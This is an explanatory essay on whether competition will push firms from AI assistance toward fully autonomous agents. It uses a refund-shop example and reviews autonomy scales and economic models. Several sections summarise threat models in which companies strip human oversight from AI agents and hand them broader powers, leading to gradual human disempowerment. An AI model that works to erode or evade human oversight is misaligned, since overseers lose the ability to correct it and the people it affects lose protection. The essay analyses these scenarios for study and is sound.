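# Will market forces push AI from assistance to full autonomy?

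## What counts as assistance, oversight and full autonomy

Automation usually moves work from people to machines a piece at a time. A firm can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to advise staff, let it act once somebody has agreed, or let it act alone. This choice has become more important with AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry out many steps toward a goal without an instruction for each step. One view is that competition steadily pushes firms toward letting AI act alone, because a rival that drops the human check saves wages and time. Another is that many firms will settle on a lasting mixture of machine work and human checking. Choosing between these views requires a way to tell how autonomous a system is.

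An online shop that receives 960 refund requests a day could use an AI system to handle them in several ways. The software could act as an adviser that reads the customer's message, looks up the order and suggests refunding $40, while a clerk decides what to do and issues the payment. It could prepare the payment but need the clerk's approval before any money leaves the account. It could issue payments itself while the clerk watches them on a screen and stops any that look wrong. Or it could issue payments alone, within limits that a manager set beforehand, and the manager would read a report on Friday.

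Developers are already planning for that last version. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for Shopify software developers, one developer proposes safeguards to make merchants comfortable with removing manual approval: a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause and handover to a person after a run of errors, and a record of every action.

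The adviser counts as assistance because the machine informs or proposes, and a person decides and acts. The clerk with the approve button is *in the loop*, because a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The clerk at the screen is *on the loop*, since the machine acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. With the Friday report, people are *out of the loop*. Nobody follows individual refunds, though people still set the goals and limits and review the results. Full autonomy means that the machine decides and acts within its task and nobody expects a person to approve or take over. Software with full autonomy over refunds may still have no control over prices.

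The same vocabulary is common in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). It also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. One weapon it discusses is the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The operator has a veto, but the military analyst Peter Singer wrote that the operator has half a second to use it, and that few will overrule what they take to be the machine's better judgment. A clerk at a marketplace that pays out twenty refunds a second is in much the same position.

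People can also keep much of their power while out of the loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-command" as a form of oversight alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, meaning that people oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The manager with the Friday report has this sort of control if she can change the limits or switch the system off.

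### The scales

The best-known general scale comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer, which in simplified form are:

1. The person works everything out and at most hands the computer an order to execute.
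2. The computer helps by listing the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
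8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

Levels 1 to 4 are assistance. At level 5 the person is in the loop, which means the machine needs her approval to act. At level 6 she is on the loop, which means the machine will act unless she stops it. From level 7 upward the machine acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out about what it does. A refund system is at level 8 if its manager can look up any payment in a log but gets no notices.

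However, a single number per system can't show that some parts of the work are more automated than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the shop, acquiring information means pulling up the order and the delivery record, and analysing it means estimating whether the parcel really went missing. Selecting a decision means choosing between a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal, and implementing the action means transferring the money.

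If the shop automates everything except the choice, the clerk still decides every case, but she bases her decisions on facts the software fetched and a fraud estimate it produced. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore make its effect on human performance the first criterion for choosing a level of automation. Their secondary criteria include the machine's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision.

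Cars have a scale of their own. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first issued it in 2014. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of that first edition, separates the levels mainly by who performs three jobs:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
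| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4, high automation | System, in some conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, in all conditions a human could manage | System | System |

SAE draws its main line between levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over all of the driving. The line between levels 3 and 4 matters more for whether people remain necessary. A level 3 driver can stop watching the road but must take the wheel when prompted. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, so a driverless taxi confined to one city is fully autonomous in the sense defined above, even though SAE reserves the word "full" for a car that can drive anywhere.

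The driving scale has no counterpart to the clerk's approve button, since nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the revised standard, also leaves out advice, since it excludes systems that only warn the driver. It grades the role that the design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed is still the driver, though a negligent one. This is nearly the reverse of Human Rights Watch's approach, which depends on whether the supervision is real. A clerk who has stopped looking at her screen of refunds is still on the loop by SAE's reasoning, but Human Rights Watch would count her as out of it.

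*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale for AI agents. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues give one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

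- With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked, and the user runs the project.
- With the user as collaborator, both work from a shared plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over any part of the work.
- With the user as consultant, the agent runs the project and asks for opinions. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way of taking over.
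- With the user as approver, the agent shows its plan only for information. It comes back when it meets an obstacle such as a login screen, or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature.
- With the user as observer, the agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The word "approver" can mislead here, because a refund agent at that level might pay 900 requests without asking anyone and send only 60 large ones to the clerk. That is much looser than having her approve every payment. Feng and colleagues also define "user" to include other AI systems as well as people, so an agent that consults its user at every turn may be consulting a second agent, with no person involved. Their level 2 therefore doesn't guarantee human involvement unless somebody checks that the user is a person.

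Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Shneiderman (2020) goes further and objects to the assumption in most scales that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. In the shop, a manager who can reverse any payment within thirty days and change the limits at will has more control over an automatic system than a clerk who can only click "approve" has over a manual one.

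### Approvals, headcount and responsibility

People who argue about autonomy often measure it differently. Some measure the share of actions that a machine takes without approval. Others count people per machine, such as pilots per aircraft or, for software, clerks per thousand cases. A lawyer is more likely to ask who has to pay or lose a licence when something goes wrong.

For software, the first measure is the easiest to get because logs record it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including its programming agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users were more inclined to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. The interruptions suggest that these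 users had moved from in the loop to on the loop, although someone who counted only approvals would conclude that they had stopped supervising.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, and found none of them satisfactory. In commerce, there is a clearer basis for assigning responsibility. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's guide to purchases by AI agents, explains that a dispute depends first on whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. To help establish this, Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates signed records of the user's instructions and of the specific purchase. With these records, a consumer can remain responsible for a purchase she never saw.

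Each of the three measures can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the shop starts with ten clerks who approve every refund and spend five minutes on each. Their reviews take 4,800 minutes a day, or ten eight-hour shifts. The shop bears the loss when a payment is wrong.

Now the shop lets the software pay small claims alone, and 720 of the 960 requests qualify. The share of refunds paid without approval rises from zero to 75%. But the shop has long wanted someone to look properly at the difficult claims, so it gives the remaining 240 twenty minutes each, which again comes to 4,800 minutes. All ten clerks keep their jobs, and the shop still bears the losses.

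Suppose instead that the shop keeps human approval for every refund, but the software prepares each case so well that a clerk needs only thirty seconds. The work shrinks to 480 minutes, and one clerk can do it. Nine jobs are gone, but the share of refunds paid without approval is still zero, so the shop would comply with a law requiring human approval.

Or suppose the shop changes nothing in the office but signs a contract that makes the software's vendor cover the loss from every wrong refund. The ten clerks still approve every payment, but the vendor now pays for the mistakes and may disagree with the shop about how many clerks the job needs.

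### How to tell steady pressure from a stable equilibrium

If competition steadily pushes firms to automate, human roles should keep shrinking wherever technology and rules allow. Shops would stop requiring clerks to approve the AI's work once they safely can, then employ fewer clerks to monitor it, and eventually employ none. The rival prediction is a stable equilibrium, an arrangement that no firm gains by leaving, given its costs, the rules and what its rivals do. Human roles would then stop shrinking at some point and stay at that level for decades, even though further automation is possible.

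Both predictions allow for a long initial decline, so a fall from ten clerks to one fits either. We can tell them apart by what happens to the remaining clerk in the twenty years after software could have replaced her.

It is hard to tell whether a business could have taken the next step toward autonomy. If the software gets one refund in ten badly wrong, the shop will keep its clerks under either view, so their presence doesn't favor one over the other. In 1978 nobody could build an undersea robot fit to work alone, so operators staying at the controls didn't show whether their employers would keep them once there was a choice. A pause is evidence of an equilibrium only once the next step is practical, and the best proof that it is practical is that someone has taken it elsewhere at a tolerable cost.

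In 2010 South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry robot for testing along its border with the North. The robot could not fire without a human command, but Human Rights Watch cites an engineering journal's report that it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. This suggests that the human command was required by choice, but it is weaker proof because the existence of an automatic mode doesn't show that the robot could be trusted to fire on its own.

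Feng and colleagues propose a trial to grade an AI agent's autonomy. Evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks alone, then add human involvement step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate. This fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is a design decision, because the trial finds the least help the agent needs and a developer may build in more. But if firms go on using much more human involvement than the trial shows to be necessary, technical immaturity cannot be the whole explanation for that involvement.

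The steady-pressure prediction applies only where rules allow, so a law that requires a human does not refute it. But blaming every halt on some rule makes the prediction impossible to refute. To judge whether a rule is responsible, researchers can look at firms it does not bind and check whether the firms it does bind are lobbying to relax it. If firms keep a human even where no law requires one, the reason is more likely to be cost or customer demand.

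The answer may also depend on what is measured. A shop could keep one clerk for twenty years while the share of refunds that AI approves without her seeing them rises from zero to 99%. Judged by headcount, the shop would look stable, even though its refund approvals had moved steadily toward full autonomy.

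## The case that competition removes people from the loop

The prediction of steady pressure grew out of a debate over whether people could keep advanced AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a nonprofit that worked on the safety of highly capable AI for neglecting this option. He called it "tool" AI, and it is what the previous section called assistance. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver can ignore. In his account, a tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and displays the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Since the calculation is the same, he thought programmers could nearly always have the software display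 the answer instead of acting on it.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage for discussion, was unconvinced and wrote, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," citing trading algorithms and autopilots.

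The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned that complaint into a full argument. Gwern thinks tool AI would lose to agents because agents act, which makes them both worth more to customers and more intelligent.

### What it costs to wait for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step took. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed.

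In the refund shop, suppose the software takes 30 seconds to prepare a payment and the clerk takes 30 seconds to approve it. Removing the clerk would make each refund twice as fast. Now suppose engineers make the software a hundred times faster, so that it needs 0.3 seconds. A refund then takes 30.3 seconds with the clerk and 0.3 seconds without her, so removing her would make it about a hundred times faster. She works as quickly as before, but each improvement to the software increases the speedup from removing her. Gwern concludes that firms may eventually replace her even with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much cheaper or faster.

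However, this limit applies to one refund at a time. A shop with ten times as many claims can hire ten times as many clerks, and no claim will take longer. For work that firms can divide up like this, the main constraint is wages. A customer whose bank takes three days to credit a refund won't notice the clerk's 30 seconds. Speed does matter where each decision depends on the last one or where being first brings in the money, as in some financial trading.

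Keeping a person in the loop can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed the moves and a human, not necessarily a grandmaster, chose among them. From around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Gwern expects that supervisors in other fields will likewise introduce more errors than they correct once they can no longer judge the AI's choices and have lost their own skill for lack of practice (deskilling).

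Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game ends in an undisputed result, so a team soon learns whether its human is helping, and a lost game doesn't harm outsiders. By contrast, a shop that removed its clerk might take months to discover that it had been paying fraudsters.

Gwern also argues that people want outcomes more than advice. Someone who asks for directions would rather arrive without driving. AI companies seem to agree. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, attributes the companies' work on agents to demand from users and excitement among investors. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who forecast in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. This is good evidence that companies expect to sell agents, but their customers could still insist on approving what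 the agents do.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it to manage its own learning, whereas a tool learns from whatever data people give it. While working on a question, such a system can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input and spend longer on hard cases. During training, it can pick the examples it will learn most from or request new ones. Software can search for better AI designs, and an AI that acts on its surroundings can try something and see what happens.

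A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. For example, a company might know that refund claims are fraudulent above some threshold between $1 and $1,000 and honest below it, but not know the threshold. An investigator can establish the truth about any one claim. A system that chooses which claims to investigate can start at $500 and halve the range each time, so it finds the threshold to the nearest dollar in about ten investigations. If someone else picked the claims at random, it would need about a thousand for the same precision. Gwern cites a result of this kind from research on active learning, the study of systems that choose their own examples. On a simple problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

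AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more practical example. Its developers first trained it to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself and tried positions that were in none of those records, which took it from professional level to better than any human.

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, as long as the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always do a tool's job by taking no action except to communicate.

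Much of this activity, though, takes place inside a computer. AlphaGo played against itself without affecting anything outside, and a developer could train a system the same way and then sell it as an adviser. The shop's approve button also doesn't stop the software from choosing its own training examples. The learning argument is therefore strong against limits on how developers train AI, but much weaker against a rule that people must approve what it does at work.

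Live experiments are an exception. If clerks always refuse a certain kind of claim, the software gets no data on what happens when the shop pays one. Gwern makes this point about expert data in general, which lacks examples of whatever experts avoid. A rival whose software acts alone can pay a few of these claims and see what happens. But the first shop could get the same information by telling its clerks to approve a few trial payments, so it would lose only some time.

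Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This concession is significant because if a lasting pressure toward autonomy meets an equally lasting obstacle, the result is a stable equilibrium. Gwern also lists an opposing work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tool AI will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

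### Two firms and a price cut

Alder and Birch are imaginary companies that process refunds for online shops. Each handles 10,000 claims a month and charges $1.50 a claim. At both companies a clerk approves every payment, which takes three minutes and costs $1.00 in wages. Each mistake costs the company $40. One claim in 200 goes wrong with approval, and one in 100 would go wrong without it.

| Cost per claim | With approval | Without approval |
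|---|---|---|
| Software | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Clerk | $1.00 | none |
| Mistakes, on average | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Total | $1.40 | $0.60 |

With clerks approving claims, each company earns 10 cents a claim, or $1,000 a month. Then Alder drops clerk approval and cuts its price to $1.20 a claim. It makes twice as many mistakes, but its margin rises to 60 cents. If the shops care only about price, Alder wins all 20,000 claims and earns $12,000 a month. Birch would lose 20 cents on every claim if it matched that price and kept its clerks, so it has to drop approval too or close.

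Suppose Birch drops approval. The two companies share the market again and undercut each other until the price is, say, 70 cents. Each is back to earning 10 cents a claim and $1,000 a month. The shops pay 80 cents less per claim, and the clerks have lost their jobs. Neither company can bring the clerks back on its own, because a claim with approval costs $1.40 to process. None of this requires the greed that Karnofsky had in mind, since Birch's owner may have thought all along that approval was worth keeping.

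The example assumes that dropping the clerk saves $1.00 a claim and adds only 20 cents of mistakes. If each mistake cost the company more than $200, the added mistakes would cost more than the clerk, and Alder would have no reason to drop the clerk first. The example also assumes that shops will switch suppliers to save 30 cents, but Alder could put pressure on Birch without cutting its price. At the old price of $1.50, Alder would earn 90 cents a claim to Birch's 10, and it could spend the difference on advertising or better software.

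### From two firms to the whole economy

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes such competition as a form of natural selection. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents meet all three because companies will use different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever work best. Nobody has to persuade companies like Birch to change, because those that don't will shrink.

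Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels speculative, about how companies stop checking AI's work. At first people examine the work carefully. After months or years in which it has needed no correction, companies remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer goals, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Even Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI allowed for the beginning of this, since he was willing to let developers skip particular steps of human review when an AI collects data, once it was clear those steps worked as intended.

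Hendrycks cites changes in how AI works as historical evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that companies will stop approving AI decisions, because they can approve each one without understanding how the AI reached it.

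Natural selection also doesn't have to favor autonomy, because what spreads depends on what customers, courts and insurers reward. If owners regularly ended up in court over their unsupervised agents, selection would favor supervised ones. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process. One of his examples suggests that selection can be slow. Microsoft's monopoly helped its Internet Explorer browser survive, and the company didn't issue the final version until 2022, long after users had begun to leave it for better browsers. A firm whose customers can't easily leave might keep its human clerks for just as long.

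In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin with firms and extend the argument to culture and government. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps so far that they can't compete at all. Companies also have reasons besides competition to replace people. They can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They have to pay payroll taxes and follow labor laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. And when people expect machines to take over a job, they stop learning how to do it. That could make the loss of oversight hard to reverse, since a company that wanted to hire people again might find nobody trained for the work.

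The larger worry of Kulveit and colleagues is that economies and governments serve people because they need them, and AI could end that need. Wages make up about 60% of GDP in the United States, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend and companies less reason to please them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. This amounts to a reply to Gwern's concession about the law, since the companies that gain most from autonomy would have the money and the motive to get restrictive laws changed.

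*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would keep human checkers useful for longer. Even if progress continued uninterrupted, competition would remove people from the loop only if firms gained by dropping human checks at each stage, in nearly every line of business. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports this claim mostly by reasoning about incentives.

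### Tool World and Agent World

An economist at the research organisation RAND has put numbers on how much an economy could gain from autonomous AI. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job in place of a person, and once computing is cheap enough they can multiply faster than the hardware they run on. The difference shows in how each economy produces its output:

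- Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
- Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here K is the stock of buildings, machines and other capital, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can match, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. Research raises A. In Tool World, AI raises the output of each human researcher by 10% to 90%, while in Agent World each AI researcher can match 1 to 20 human researchers.

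Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations. On average, GDP grew by 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. An economy without AI would have grown by 1.8% a year, so tools added only about 0.2 points.

In different places, the report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as "three times", about 3.6 times and "nearly four times" as large as Tool World's. All three refer to the same result, an average of 3.55 times, so 3.6 is the most accurate. (Compared with an economy without AI, the average is 3.68 times.) But a few extreme runs, in which Agent World ends up hundreds of times larger or more, pull the 3.55 average up. If the two economies grew at their median rates of 4.6% and 2.0% for twenty years, Agent World's would be only about 1.65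 times as large, which is a better guide to an ordinary run.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, though only by about 0.1 points a year. This happened when computing power was scarce and the agents were inefficient. This result seems to conflict with Gwern's proof that an agent can always do a tool's job. This may be because, in the equations, human researchers in Agent World get no help from AI tools, and a small number of weak agents can't make up for that.

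Most of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The number of people limits growth in Tool World, and US population growth in the model slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. Agent World doesn't have this limit because it can build more workers, so Sytsma calls its faster growth unsurprising. He also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people to find an upper bound. He assumes that agents are safe and that workers move smoothly into other roles. If agents needed people to work alongside them, the number of people would limit growth in Agent World too.

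The model does not include an economy in which agents do most of the work and people approve some of it, but it does allow the agents' share of research to vary. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improves. Where they make up 90% or more, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. If that were right, countries that used agents only partly would miss most of the benefit. Sytsma still thinks caution could be justified. To make up for the lost growth up to 2045, the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He calls this a fairly low bar when the danger is a catastrophe.

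### What a firm gains, and what buyers can see

A gain of this size for a whole economy doesn't mean that a particular firm will want to drop its human checks. Much of Agent World's extra growth comes from new ideas that raise productivity everywhere, and the firm that pays for the research captures only some of that gain. The model also contains no rival firms or countries, so it can't show what competition would make anyone do. A refund company decides whether to keep its clerks based on its own costs and customers. If its mistakes fall on other people, it may profit from dropping human approval even when total costs rise, so its incentive can also exceed the benefit to society.

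Whether Alder can compete without clerks depends on the buyers. Suppose each wrongly handled refund costs $400, and the client shop bears the whole loss. Alder charges 30 cents a claim and gets one claim in 100 wrong, so its errors cost the shop an average of $4.00 a claim. Birch keeps its clerks, charges $1.30 and gets one claim in 200 wrong, which costs the shop an average of $2.00. Including the fee, a shop pays $4.30 a claim with Alder and $3.30 with Birch. Shops that know this will choose Birch, although its price is more than four times as high.

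If shops can't tell which company has clerks, Alder can say that it checks everything too, and nobody has a reason to pay Birch's extra dollar. Birch loses its customers even though its service is the better value. The technology and wages are the same, and only the buyers' information has changed. Buyers could get that information through audits, though an audit would have to check that the clerks read claims before approving them, not just that the clerks are there. Buyers could also demand that the processor cover its own mistakes, in which case Alder would need to charge at least $4.20 and Birch only $3.20.

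Some buyers may pay for a human check on principle, as some people pay more for fair-trade coffee. Kulveit and colleagues list purchases that reflect people's values among the ways humans steer the economy. They expect this influence to fade as people's share of spending falls, but consumers still account for most spending.

Progress in AI is a bigger threat to Birch. Suppose the software improves until it gets only one claim in 500 wrong without a clerk, and a clerk would still catch half of those mistakes. Each check now saves the client an average of 40 cents but still costs a dollar. Even a client that knows exactly what it is buying will choose Alder, unless Birch can check a claim for less than 40 cents.

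## The case that partial automation is where costs settle

Birch's clerks stopped being worth their wages because the software had improved, and in that example the improvement was free. In practice accuracy costs money, and each further gain usually costs more than the one before. If removing the last few errors costs more than paying people to deal with them, a firm does best to stop short of full automation, and a rival that automates fully will have higher costs.

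Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and IBM, built a model of this argument in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) and estimated it for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement, both in the long run and on the way to full automation.

### Where a firm stops

A firm in the model decides whether to use AI for a task and, if so, how accurate a system to build. Without AI, the task costs W, the wages of the people who do it. With AI, it costs:

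total cost = W × [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] + κ

Here δ is the share of the workers' time that AI could in principle replace, r is the share of that time that the chosen system does replace, and κ is the cost of the system. A more accurate system raises both r and κ. The cost of the system breaks down as:

κ = c_F + c_D × D + c_T × M × T + c_I × I

The engineers cost c_F regardless of the system's accuracy. D is the amount of training data, M the size of the model, T the number of training steps and I the computing time needed to run the finished system. The other c's are prices. More data, a larger model and longer training all improve accuracy, but each further increase improves it less. Because of these patterns, known as scaling laws, κ rises steeply as accuracy nears perfection.

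To find r, Li and colleagues measure work as the removal of uncertainty. Suppose an inspector in a returns warehouse looks at photos and decides whether each item is damaged. If both answers are equally likely, her uncertainty before she looks is ln 2, or 0.69. This is the task's entropy, which in general is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. With 500 equally likely answers it would be 6.21. A competent worker brings the uncertainty down to some required level, H_req. The AI brings it part of the way, to H_AI, and the worker does the rest:

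r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1

H_AI is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the system gave to the right answer. If inspectors never make mistakes, H_req is zero, and a system that always gives the right answer a probability of 87% (H_AI = 0.14) saves 80% of the time inspectors spend looking. At 94% (H_AI = 0.06), it saves 91%.

Li and colleagues estimate those two savings for a small and a medium system on a two-answer task. The medium system has four times the data and a model twenty times as large, trained for five times as many steps. Training it therefore takes a hundred times as much computing, to save an extra 11 percentage points of labour.

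Suppose the warehouse spends $2.5 million a year on inspection, with $2 million going to looking at photos and $0.5 million to handling parcels, which a vision system can't do. The system prices below are invented.

| System | Wages ($ million) | AI ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Small, saves 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Medium, saves 91% | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
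| Perfect, saves 100% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Moving from the small system to the medium one saves $0.22 million in wages but costs $0.30 million, so the warehouse chooses the small one. A competitor that bought the perfect system would spend more than it would with no AI.

The step from uncertainty to working time is the part of the model I would trust least outside a laboratory.

Li and colleagues rely on experiments in which people take longer to choose as entropy rises, but most of those choices take seconds. The model also leaves out the cost of finding the AI's mistakes. An inspector who has to look at every photo for them won't save 80% of her time.

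### From 11% to nearly everything

To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty. They applied the results to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. They surveyed 3,778 people to estimate the error rates of typical workers and of someone guessing blindfolded. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through an online panel and required only two years' work experience and familiarity with the occupation.

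If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. For the other 89.2%, the cheapest choice is no AI, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The engineers alone cost about $3.5 million over a system's five-year life, a figure based on a single IBM project, and most firms spend far less than that on any one visual task.

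Full automation becomes the cheaper choice when firms share a system. If one system serves every firm in an industry group, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If one serves the whole economy, the share reaches 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that. In the warehouse example, if ten identical warehouses split the price of a system, each one's total cost is $0.98 million with the small system, $0.79 million with the medium one and $0.75 million with the perfect one. Splitting the price moves full automation of the photo work from the worst choice to the best, without any improvement in the technology.

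Difficult tasks take longer to automate fully. With systems shared across an industry group, AI would take over almost all the visual work of airport security screeners, who sort images into a few categories. It would take over less than half the visual work of zoologists, who have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal, and would complete none of that work alone. But where automation remains partial at this scale, AI does 93% of the visual work on average.

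These figures cast doubt on the conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. They support it for complex tasks and for firms that must build their own systems, but they point to full automation for routine visual work that many firms share. Li and colleagues call economy-wide sharing an upper bound, but sharing within an industry already produces most of the increase.

### Agents sold to everyone

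Developers of general-purpose AI agents train a model once and sell access to everyone, which is close to the economy-wide case. A shop that rents such an agent pays for use and setup, while millions of other customers help pay for the training. If the model carries over, the shop should automate much more than it would with its own software.

It is uncertain whether Li and colleagues' curve applies to much larger models or to open-ended tasks. The largest model they trained had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they warn against applying the curve far outside the range they tested. They excluded very large models mainly because they were studying models adapted to one specific task, and the largest models are often general-purpose. They add that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on visual tasks of reasonable complexity. Their measure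 of labour saved also requires a list of possible answers, which exists for sorting photos but not for writing to an angry customer and negotiating a partial refund.

Li and colleagues expect the same broad pattern with language models, because they also show diminishing returns. Each customer also brings some costs that can't be shared with others. Somebody has to connect the agent to the shop's order system, explain its returns policy and deal with the supplier that doesn't label its boxes. The economy-wide estimate spreads engineering costs over all users, so it probably overstates how much shops would automate. People are most likely to keep the work that is specific to one firm and too rare to justify more engineering.

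The model identifies the cheapest arrangement at given prices, but that arrangement may not be a stable equilibrium over the next twenty years. The model assumes that computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.22 a year, which would cut its cost to a tenth in about twelve years. Engineers' wages and data costs may not fall with it, but a large enough drop in the total cost would have the same effect as sharing did for the ten warehouses.

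### Slow adoption and the move into oversight

Organisations change slowly, which may also lead them to keep people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, which spreads it through society. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting that tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take much longer than the first, partly because a model's test scores don't show whether products based on it are useful.

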